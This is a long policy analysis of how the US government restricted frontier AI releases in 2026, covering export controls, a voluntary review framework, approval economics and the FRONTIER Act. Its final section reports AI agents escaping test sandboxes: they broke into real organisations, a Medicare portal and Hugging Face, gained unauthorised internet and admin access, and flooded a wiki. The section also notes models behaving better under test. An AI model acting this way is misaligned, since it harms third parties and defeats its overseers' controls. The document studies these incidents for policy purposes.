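Meanwhile, officials were writing the voluntary framework that the June order called for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House reviewed the finished text with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. The order did not classify the framework itself, but an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

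The public knows about the final text mainly from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the text covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form. This makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

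The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, so it provides no review for the one kind of release that a developer cannot reverse. Companies outside the meetings, many of them smaller, had to guess at the rules, and developers of open models had little part in the preview. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published.

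The review of Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" cyber level, is still the clearest public evidence of the process in use. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman stressed that the review was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The government has not published how long the reviewers took or whether they asked for changes.

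### A licence without a licensing law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes approval of AI models by a body like the FDA, but it considers the 2026 arrangement, which it calls "a licensing system in disguise", worse in some respects. An approval system created by Congress would limit the regulator's powers, require it to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the press. Developers still don't know what makes a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

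Anthropic had worked with government testers before it released Fable 5, and the Commerce Department acted against it anyway. The case suggests that taking part in the voluntary tests gives a developer little protection. Cato goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that companies that avoid the tests will probably face retaliation.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes many of the same criticisms as Cato, although it accepts that the executive may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly warns that a president could show favouritism by secretly holding back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in release its own.

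Anthropic already had reason to suspect the government of hostility. In February the Defense Department had moved to label it a supply-chain risk, after the company sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. There is no public proof that this dispute influenced the export controls. But the government could have addressed the suspicion by giving its technical reasons for the controls and did not do so.

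The Cato Institute overstated the problem in October when it said that a company has no way to challenge such a decision in court if the government doesn't have to publish its reasoning. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label. According to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. Export controls are harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review. A court would also probably not have ruled within the 18 days that the controls lasted.

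Officials have reasonable arguments for speed and some secrecy. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and if a bypass had really unlocked its hacking ability, a month of hearings would have given criminals a month to use it. Publishing a working jailbreak would also spread it. But neither argument explains why the directive omitted the details Anthropic needed to repair the fault. The government could also keep the technique secret and still publish its reasons once the developer has fixed the problem.

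### Did OpenAI comply out of fear?

OpenAI received its request within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of that order. Altman publicly called the limited preview bad news, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Altman's stated reasons for cooperating are that government testing is good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and that close work with safety institutes will matter more as models improve. OpenAI could believe this and still fear an export control, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone which motive was stronger.

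The threat became explicit in an October interview. Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and a member of the president's task force on superintelligence, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Korean broadcaster SBS reports that he cited the June order as an example. He also compared AI companies that ask for stricter regulation to drunk drivers who want someone else to stop the car. After the interview, any developer asked to join the nominally voluntary review knew that the government might use these powers against it if it refused.

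### Formal and practical control

The two cases show that the US government can stop an American company's hosted model within hours, even without a law on AI releases, but not how far this power extends. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a company could obey the same directive and keep serving American citizens, though it might struggle to run the model without its foreign engineers.

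OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused. Both interventions also ended within three weeks, so it is unknown whether the government could keep a model off the market for a year if the developer were willing to fight. Nor did the interventions cover everyone with similar technology. According to Anthropic's evidence, anyone who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could have used Kimi K2.7 throughout the suspension.

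The government's ability to stop a model does not guarantee that it can judge one. CAISI, which tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

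## Should a regulator be able to approve or block an AI release?

The export controls of June 2026 let officials stop Fable 5 without saying what would make it safe enough. Congress could replace that improvised power with an explicit one, either by requiring developers to get approval before every frontier release, as the FAA requires for a new aircraft design, or by leaving releases to developers and letting an official stop the dangerous ones. Which works better depends largely on how well anyone can test a model. A regulator with a poor test would hold back useful models and still let dangerous ones through.

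### The case for approval

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that frontier models pose a distinct regulatory problem. A model can have dangerous capabilities that its developer did not expect. Once the model is in use, the developer can't reliably prevent misuse, and the capabilities may spread to others through theft, copying or open release. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step, but that governments would have to help set safety standards, see more of what developers were doing and make them comply with the standards. They considered several ways to do this, including licensing.

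*Certified Safe* (2024), a report by Salvador, sets out a licensing scheme based on the FAA's type certification. It would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computation. Before training starts, the developer would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how its capabilities will grow and agree on security measures with the regulator. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. If the results satisfy the regulator, the developer would receive a deployment card that lists the conditions for using the model and the safety work the developer must continue after deployment.

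Salvador thinks the industry suits this kind of control. Developers follow much the same steps to build frontier models, and the models are so expensive that a regulator would have few to examine. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do, and needing approval gives them a reason to share what they know.

The usual precedent is medicine. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of the drug sulfanilamide. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not the toxicity. About a month later an outside laboratory tested the product for toxicity and found diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died before FDA inspectors recovered the remaining stock. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, although the FDA had only 60 days to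 refuse. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress gave the FDA more time and the power to demand trials showing that a drug worked. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had rejected the American application for thalidomide.

Massengill could have found the poison with an existing test, but no law required it to run one. A frontier AI developer may run every test it knows of and still miss a danger, so the drug precedent supports regulatory approval of AI releases only to the extent that regulators can find tests worth requiring.

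### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell examine what makes the FDA's veto work and ask whether the same conditions exist for AI. Drug regulators need a product they can define, tests that measure its risks, and ways to detect and punish companies that evade the rules. Hospitals, insurers, professional bodies and statisticians outside the FDA provide much of this support.

A drug's molecule stays the same after a regulator approves it, so doctors can apply results from thousands of past patients to the next one. But AI developers, and often their customers, can change a model after approval by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or connecting it to software tools. Any of these changes may alter the risk, so the regulator has to decide which ones count as a new product. Developers will spend much of their time waiting if every change needs approval, but if few do,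 the approved model may soon differ from the one people use.

Aviation regulators issue amended certificates for new versions of an aircraft, and an AI regulator could do something similar for hosted models with named versions. It would have much more trouble with the thousands of variants that people can make from open weights. Businesses that build products on someone else's model pose a related problem, because they may choose the safeguards that matter most but often lack the expertise and inside information to test the model as thoroughly as its developer can.

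Tests are the weaker point. Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage, estimate how often it occurs and judge its severity. Trials can be large enough for ordinary statistics to work. With AI, regulators may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be dangers that no one has thought of.

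Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that supervisors use on financial institutions. The stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teams can likewise test only the scenarios they imagine. A model may also learn in training to behave better in tests than in use.

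Testers can measure some AI risks more directly than others. For cyberattacks, they can give a model a real browser and see whether it builds a working attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. They can't release a pathogen to find out whether a model's advice works, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. The FDA also uses substitutes, approving many drugs on measures such as tumour growth because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Researchers still argue about how well some of these measures predict survival, but they can check the measures against later deaths. An AI regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes to check its substitutes against.

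Even a good test helps only if the regulator learns the results. Drug companies register their trials and depend on outside clinics to run them, which makes a trial hard to hide. AI developers can run tests on their own computers and may not record a bad result. Enforcement is also easier for drugs because few insurers will pay for an unapproved medicine, whereas a business can buy access to an AI model directly.

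The scale of frontier training makes an AI regulator's job somewhat easier. A large run uses so much computing power that the company renting out the machines may notice it, and few developers can afford one. More efficient methods could weaken this check by letting smaller organisations build capable models. Drug regulation shows how quickly a regulator can lose influence after approving a product. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies that the FDA had required or agreed with them for drugs it approved in 2008. An AI regulator that approves a model on the promise of more safety work should expect some of that work not to happen, unless approval of the next model depends on it.

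All this assumes the regulator has enough skilled people. Carpenter and Ezell do not list capability as a separate condition, but they point out that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and collected hundreds of indicators on each bank every quarter. CAISI's budget would pay for a tiny fraction of that workforce. Congress could increase the budget fairly quickly, but the regulator would still lack a reliable test for catastrophic risk if researchers had not invented one.

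Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, mainly because the risks lack established indicators and the rules would be hard to enforce, but they don't rule out approval later. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them after sale, and added approval before sale three decades later. Regulators could likewise use AI reporting rules to learn what to measure before they receive a veto. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst harm might occur while regulators are still learning and leave no way to recover.

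### How good does the test have to be?

A developer can expect to gain from releasing a model even when society as a whole expects to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release is worth 10, all of which goes to the developer, and that there is a 2% chance the model is dangerous and causes harm of 1,000. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, its expected share is 2% of 100, or 2, so it expects to gain 8 and releases the model. The expected harm to society as a whole is 2% of 1,000, or 20, so society expects to lose 10.

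Now suppose a regulator tests every model and blocks those that fail. The test wrongly fails 10% of safe models and catches a share *s* of dangerous ones. Society gets 10 from each model that passes and loses 1,000 from each dangerous model that the test misses:

expected value = 10 × [0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × (1 − s)] − 1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − s) = 8.82 − 19.8 × (1 − s)

| Rule | Share of models released | Society's expected result |
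|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | 100% | −10 |
| Test catches 40% of dangerous models | 89.4% | −3.1 |
| Regulator blocks everything | 0% | 0 |
| Test catches 80% of dangerous models | 88.6% | +4.9 |

The result becomes positive once the test catches about 55% of dangerous models. Below that, the weak test still does better than leaving the decision to the developer, but a complete ban would do better still. A model that passes the weaker test in the table has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, and with these numbers a release is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1%. A regulator who knew how weak the test was would therefore refuse even the models that passed it.

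False alarms matter much less here. If the better test wrongly failed half of all safe models instead of a tenth, society would still gain about 0.9. But false alarms matter more when dangerous models are rare. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, society would gain 9 with no regulator and 8.8 with the better test, because it would lose more from false alarms than it would gain from preventing disasters. The two options break even when roughly one model in 800 is dangerous.

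Nobody has reliable figures for any of these inputs for a frontier model. One careful person could estimate the chance of disaster at 2%, another at 0.1%, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same regulator. Much of the argument over approval is a disagreement about these numbers, so better evaluations would do more to settle it than debate about regulatory philosophy.

### Why a final yes or no is not enough

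Economists often prefer to make a company pay for the harm it causes, so that it weighs the harm itself. In the example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose 10 and would hold the model back. This fails if the company cannot pay 1,000 or underestimates the chance of disaster. A developer that puts the chance at 0.5% expects to pay 5 and earn 10, so it still releases the model.

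In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model this problem over two periods. In the first, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone or try it on a limited number of users. In the second, the developer can use what it has learned to decide whether to release the algorithm fully or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

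Leaving aside harm to the users themselves, which the economists also consider, their model has *N* people and a developer. Each user gains *u* and pays the developer a price equal to that gain. Each user also causes an expected harm *h* to every person in society, including the developer. The developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it wants a full release whenever *u* is greater than *h*. Society benefits only if *u* is greater than (*N* + 1) × *h*, because the harm falls on all *N* people and the developer. The developer's optimism widens this gap, since its estimate of *h* is lower than society's.

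A trial may reveal how harmful the algorithm is, and a larger trial is more likely to do so. With *m* users, the chance of learning something useful is (*m*/*κ*)^α, where *κ* is the number of users that guarantees a result and α, between 0 and 1, determines how the chance rises with the size of the trial. If the risk is too high for immediate release, the best trial size, up to a maximum of *κ*, is:

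m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

Λ (lambda) is the expected benefit of learning about the algorithm divided by the harm from exposing one more person to it during the trial. The developer's Λ is larger than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm and expects better results, so it runs too large a trial.

This example also uses invented numbers: a million people, *κ* of 10,000 and α of one half. If the developer's Λ is 0.016, it wants 6,400 trial users. If society's Λ is 0.004, the best number for society is 400. The smaller trial has a 20% chance of producing useful information and the larger one 80%, but adding 6,000 users causes more expected harm than the higher chance of useful information is worth to society.

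Requiring approval only for the full release does not produce the best outcome, because a regulator could make the right final decision and still have let the developer expose too many people during the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the algorithm is safe enough for immediate release and, if not, caps the number of trial users. After the trial, it either approves the full release or orders the developer to withdraw. The regulator does not need to know how optimistic the developer is, because any developer that wants a larger trial will enroll as many users as the cap allows.

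Taxes do not work as well in the model. A developer that must pay for actual damage will take too much risk if it expects the damage to be small. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects, but it would have to adjust the charge for the developer's beliefs, and developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. Limited liability, which caps what a company can lose, further weakens the charge for actual damage, while the two-stage rule still works.

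The economists have changed their advice since their first version. In a working paper revised in January 2024, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that regulatory approval was insufficient because developers would still create algorithms that were too risky. In that version's model, the developer also chose how novel its algorithm would be, and approval at the end came too late to correct that choice. They recommended mandatory testing combined with liability, and saw it as an advantage that developers would not need approval. In the 2025 version, they removed the choice of novelty, added disagreement about risk, and recommended approval in two stages instead. They kept the two-stage rule in the latest version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026).

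The change is a reason for caution, because two reasonable sets of assumptions led the same economists to different policies. The later model also assumes that the developer can completely reverse the first release, which is roughly true for hosted AI systems but false for those with open weights. It treats the regulator's estimate of the risk as society's own, ignoring political motives and favouritism. It also assumes that harm rises steadily with the number of users, but a trial with 400 trusted companies might reveal ordinary faults and still provide little evidence of what one skilled criminal would do with the AI system.

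The two-stage rule is still practical. Developers already release models to selected partners first, and the 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers resembled a capped trial. A law could require such a trial, fix its size and set out publicly in advance what the developer must show before wider release. The GPT-5.6 preview had no published criteria for wider release.

### The powers proposed in Congress

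The main American proposals mostly avoid a general approval system. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a U.S. House bill that would let developers release models without permission but allow the Secretary of Commerce to stop them in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, as Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

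The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An order could cover everything or only certain users, purposes or means of access, so the secretary could block one risky feature and leave the rest running. To issue an order, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending. The bill's test for catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage.

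An order would begin as provisional, which requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.

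To keep a restriction in place longer, the secretary would need to issue a final order that gives the facts and reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for judging the risk, the secretary would first have to apply them to the model. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary would have to lift an order once the developer met the order's conditions or the imminent risk had passed. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

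The secretary would also get warnings from private verifiers. The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. In routine assessments, the verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the same comparison as in the worked example, with the same numbers missing.

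The bill would make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026 and officials had imposed the export controls because of such a risk, Anthropic would have had grounds to challenge them. The government could try to avoid the limit by citing another national security concern.

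Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could order a halt, and only if there were a near-term risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The NSA review in the American AI Security Act would instead take place before release.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Its text, as reproduced by congress.wiki, bars developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they comply with their duties under the programme, and sets fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers could be banned from deploying a system for refusing to cooperate, which is different from a regulator being able to block a cooperative developer's model because it did badly in the tests.

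| Proposal | Who may stop a release | On what grounds | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Immediately, if there is no time for notice |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion | Once the judge rules |
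| American AI Security Act | NSA | Recommendations from its own review | Review before release, lasting 30 days and extendable by 30 |
| S. 2938 | Nobody case by case; the ban follows from non-compliance | Failure to meet duties under the evaluation programme | From the start |

In September 2026 LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In December the federal government still had no general power to block an AI release.

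### Delay and foreign rivals

Approval takes time, and people who would benefit from a model go without it while they wait. The delay can also reduce safety, since a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them. Carpenter and Ezell observe that most of the cost of drug regulation comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. A faster decision would therefore save less than companies hope, unless the regulator also required fewer tests.

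The acceptable delay depends on what the tests achieve. In the worked example, the better test produces a gain of 4.9, so the review is worthwhile even if waiting loses nearly half the value of the release. With the weaker test, no delay is worthwhile. A capped trial also reduces the loss from delay, because the users who need the model most can use it during the review.

Congress could set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but it would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object in time, and the American AI Security Act would work the same way. This protects developers from a slow agency. But an agency with too few staff loses its veto when several difficult models arrive together, so a short deadline makes sense only if the agency has enough funding to meet it.

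The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. If an American regulator blocks a dangerous model and a foreign company releases an equivalent one, Americans may suffer the harm anyway and lose the benefit of the domestic product. Carpenter and Ezell warn that lighter rules abroad could also attract laboratories and data centres.

Suppose, in the worked example, that whenever the regulator blocks a dangerous model, there is a 50% chance that a foreign rival releases one that does the same damage. If we ignore any benefits from the rival's model and assume it adds no harm when the domestic one is already out, society's result with the better test falls from a gain of 4.9 to a loss of 3.1, which is still much better than the loss of 10 with no regulator. If the rival always releases an equivalent model, the loss is 11.1, slightly worse than with no regulator.

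The objection is therefore strong when rivals are close behind the blocked model and weak when they are far behind. The Fable 5 suspension was hard to justify on these grounds, because Kimi K2.7 apparently already had the disputed ability. A regulator could account for this by asking what a model adds to the tools people already have. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by excluding weapons help that is already publicly available.

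When one country sets strict rules, standards elsewhere can rise rather than fall. European countries long approved medicines on weaker evidence than the FDA required. Over decades, Europe moved towards the American standard, though many people had expected the gap to weaken that standard. Many observers now consider Europe's drug regulation the more stringent. But a frontier model may lose its lead within months, so an AI approval system would need agreements with other countries much sooner than the FDA did.

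### Capture and political misuse

A regulator may come to serve the companies it oversees, a problem economists call capture. Guerreiro and colleagues list capture among the problems their model leaves out. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance teams, and an agency that needs AI experts will hire many of them from those developers. Incumbents might welcome an expensive approval process because it would keep smaller rivals out.

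Limiting the rules to the largest companies removes part of that advantage. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a small company would not have to pay a licensed verifier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on how independent the verifiers were. Such rules cannot stop officials from coming to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. But developers set their own thresholds today, so a partly captured regulator might still be stricter than the companies alone. It would be worse if approval reassured the public and protected the developer from criticism without adding any real scrutiny.

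Reactions to the June suspension showed that people on both the left and the right worry about political misuse. Supporters of a statutory power can reply that presidents have already restricted models without one, and that Congress could require the published reasons and appeals that the Cato Institute found missing in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. The secretary is a political appointee and would not need the agreement of the bill's technical official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the secretary also appoints. A provisional order would not require a technical assessment, and the department would have to publish only final orders. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A suspension as short as the June export controls, which lasted 18 days, could therefore start and end without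 a judge examining the evidence. The developer could still seek a hearing inside the department, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

Anthropic's draft gives better protection against a vindictive administration because a judge must agree before the government can act. But this makes it slower, and if a model has begun helping people attack hospitals, more attacks could happen during the few days spent preparing a case. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary act alone for a few days and then requiring a court order to continue. Mistakenly taking a hosted model offline for a weekend would do some harm to its customers, but much less than a 45-day suspension would.

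### Waiting for an imminent catastrophe

An official can also use an emergency power too late. In the worked example, a 2% chance of disaster justifies holding the model back, but a secretary might struggle to describe such a risk as imminent. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material" risk and gives no probability. An official who fears losing in court may wait for clearer evidence, even though the clearest would come only after an attack.

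A lower threshold would allow earlier action, but it would also make the emergency power close to licensing, without a licensing system's published standards. Developers want a high threshold because, as Anthropic warned over Fable 5, every narrow bypass could otherwise lead to a recall. The 72-hour referral by verifiers makes a high threshold less dangerous because it can bring a warning before anyone is hurt. The secretary could also act before launch, even during training or internal use, where some of the harm may arise. For hosted models, combining this suspension power with a capped trial could achieve much of what approval is meant to achieve.

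A regulator can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them, but not strangers who already had the files. The argument for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, at least when they are well ahead of those already available to download.

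Requiring approval for open models would have drawbacks too. Independent researchers and small companies rely on these models because they can study and change them without a large developer's permission, and a regulator with a weak test might refuse nearly all of the most capable ones. Still, if Congress wanted to try approval on a narrow class of releases first, open models would be the obvious choice. The voluntary framework of August 2026, by contrast, leaves them out.

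## What does control at the point of release miss?

Even a regulator with a reliable test and a veto over every release would probably not have prevented the best-documented AI accidents of 2026, because they happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing models. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the largest accident. A release decision also covers only one version of a model at one moment, and it doesn't affect models that somebody else publishes.

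### Harm before release

The earliest known case dates from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

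On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents released in November. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian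 government health portal* (2026) reports that an official inquiry will examine why.

The largest incident hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it mainly to an internal research model. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which OpenAI's restrictions prohibited. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI resumed its tests, and from 10 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

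From 26 June to 9 July, OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from the public while the US government tested it. On the first day of that period, agents in OpenAI's research systems gained administrator access to an internal software service. The government's review concerned GPT-5.6, which OpenAI wanted to sell, but the greater danger that month came mostly from a model that OpenAI was keeping in-house.

On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent an outside chatbot about 20 questions, including one about the capital of France. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A staff member acknowledged it within three minutes, according to *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* by the Bloomberg reporter Lynn Doan. But the automatic shutdown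 failed, and it took about two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand.

| Incident | Date | Stage | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Testing | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | Testing | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 10–13 July | Testing | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
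| Outside chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | Training | Within minutes | Unclear | 25 September |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. A deadline of 15 days from discovery, like California's for critical safety incidents, would have roughly halved the reporting time. It would not have shortened the time to discovery, because OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed old records of its agents' activity.

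Companies may also withhold what they find. In September, outside researchers discovered about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. In a September letter, ten members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern" and objected to the companies' "clearly risky testing protocols", according to FedScoop's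 *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

Requiring approval before release could make the testing problem worse. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters and monitoring it adds for customers, because it wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions. A regulator that approves releases would want similar tests, and probably more of them, so it would also need rules on how developers contain a model during a test.

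Spot checks would not be enough to enforce such rules. The three Anthropic incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. An inspector who read a random sample of 5,000 runs would have had only about a one in five chance of seeing any of the six. A regulator would do better to require developers to search all their records automatically, and then check that the search works.

### Use inside the company

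Internal deployment grew fast in 2026. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude produced more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is only a rough guide.

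OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed, according to Help Net Security. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the company's monitoring system reviews tens of millions of interactions with coding agents that its own staff use.

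A company can use a model internally before any release decision. That model may also have access that customers never get, such as to source code and research computers. During the July incident, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A model that writes code for training or testing can also introduce errors that affect its successor, and those errors may be hard to find by the time a regulator examines the successor.

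Blocking a release doesn't necessarily stop internal use. The developer could keep using the model in its own research for months, with fewer outsiders watching than if customers had it. A slow approval process would have a similar effect, because the most capable model would be used only internally for longer.

Internal use can also make a later release safer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access. A rule that made internal use very difficult would deprive developers of such information. Capping the number of users and what the model can access would preserve much of that benefit,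 as with the capped trials that Guerreiro and colleagues proposed for customers.

The EU's AI Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act both cover some internal use, and US states may have influence too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that state attorneys general have already secured commitments from OpenAI on how it tests and supervises unreleased models and when it resumes work after a problem.

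### Changes after approval

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it works.

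ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but the same thing could happen with a test that does. Suppose a law required approval for any model that scored above 80% on a hacking test. With scores like Astra's, a model would fall below the threshold when tested with the standard software and above it with the other software. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the standard software gives the fairer comparison between companies. A safety regulator should care more about the higher score, because an attacker will use whatever software works best. The regulator could require developers to test with the strongest software they have, but a customer may build something better a month after approval.

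Writing about risk assessment in general, Ziosi and colleagues also argue that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the systems it is connected to, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An approval could name the tools the regulator considered and require a new test before the developer adds a tool that lets the model do much more, such as make payments or run for days without supervision. It would be harder to write a rule for a long series of small updates that each change little.

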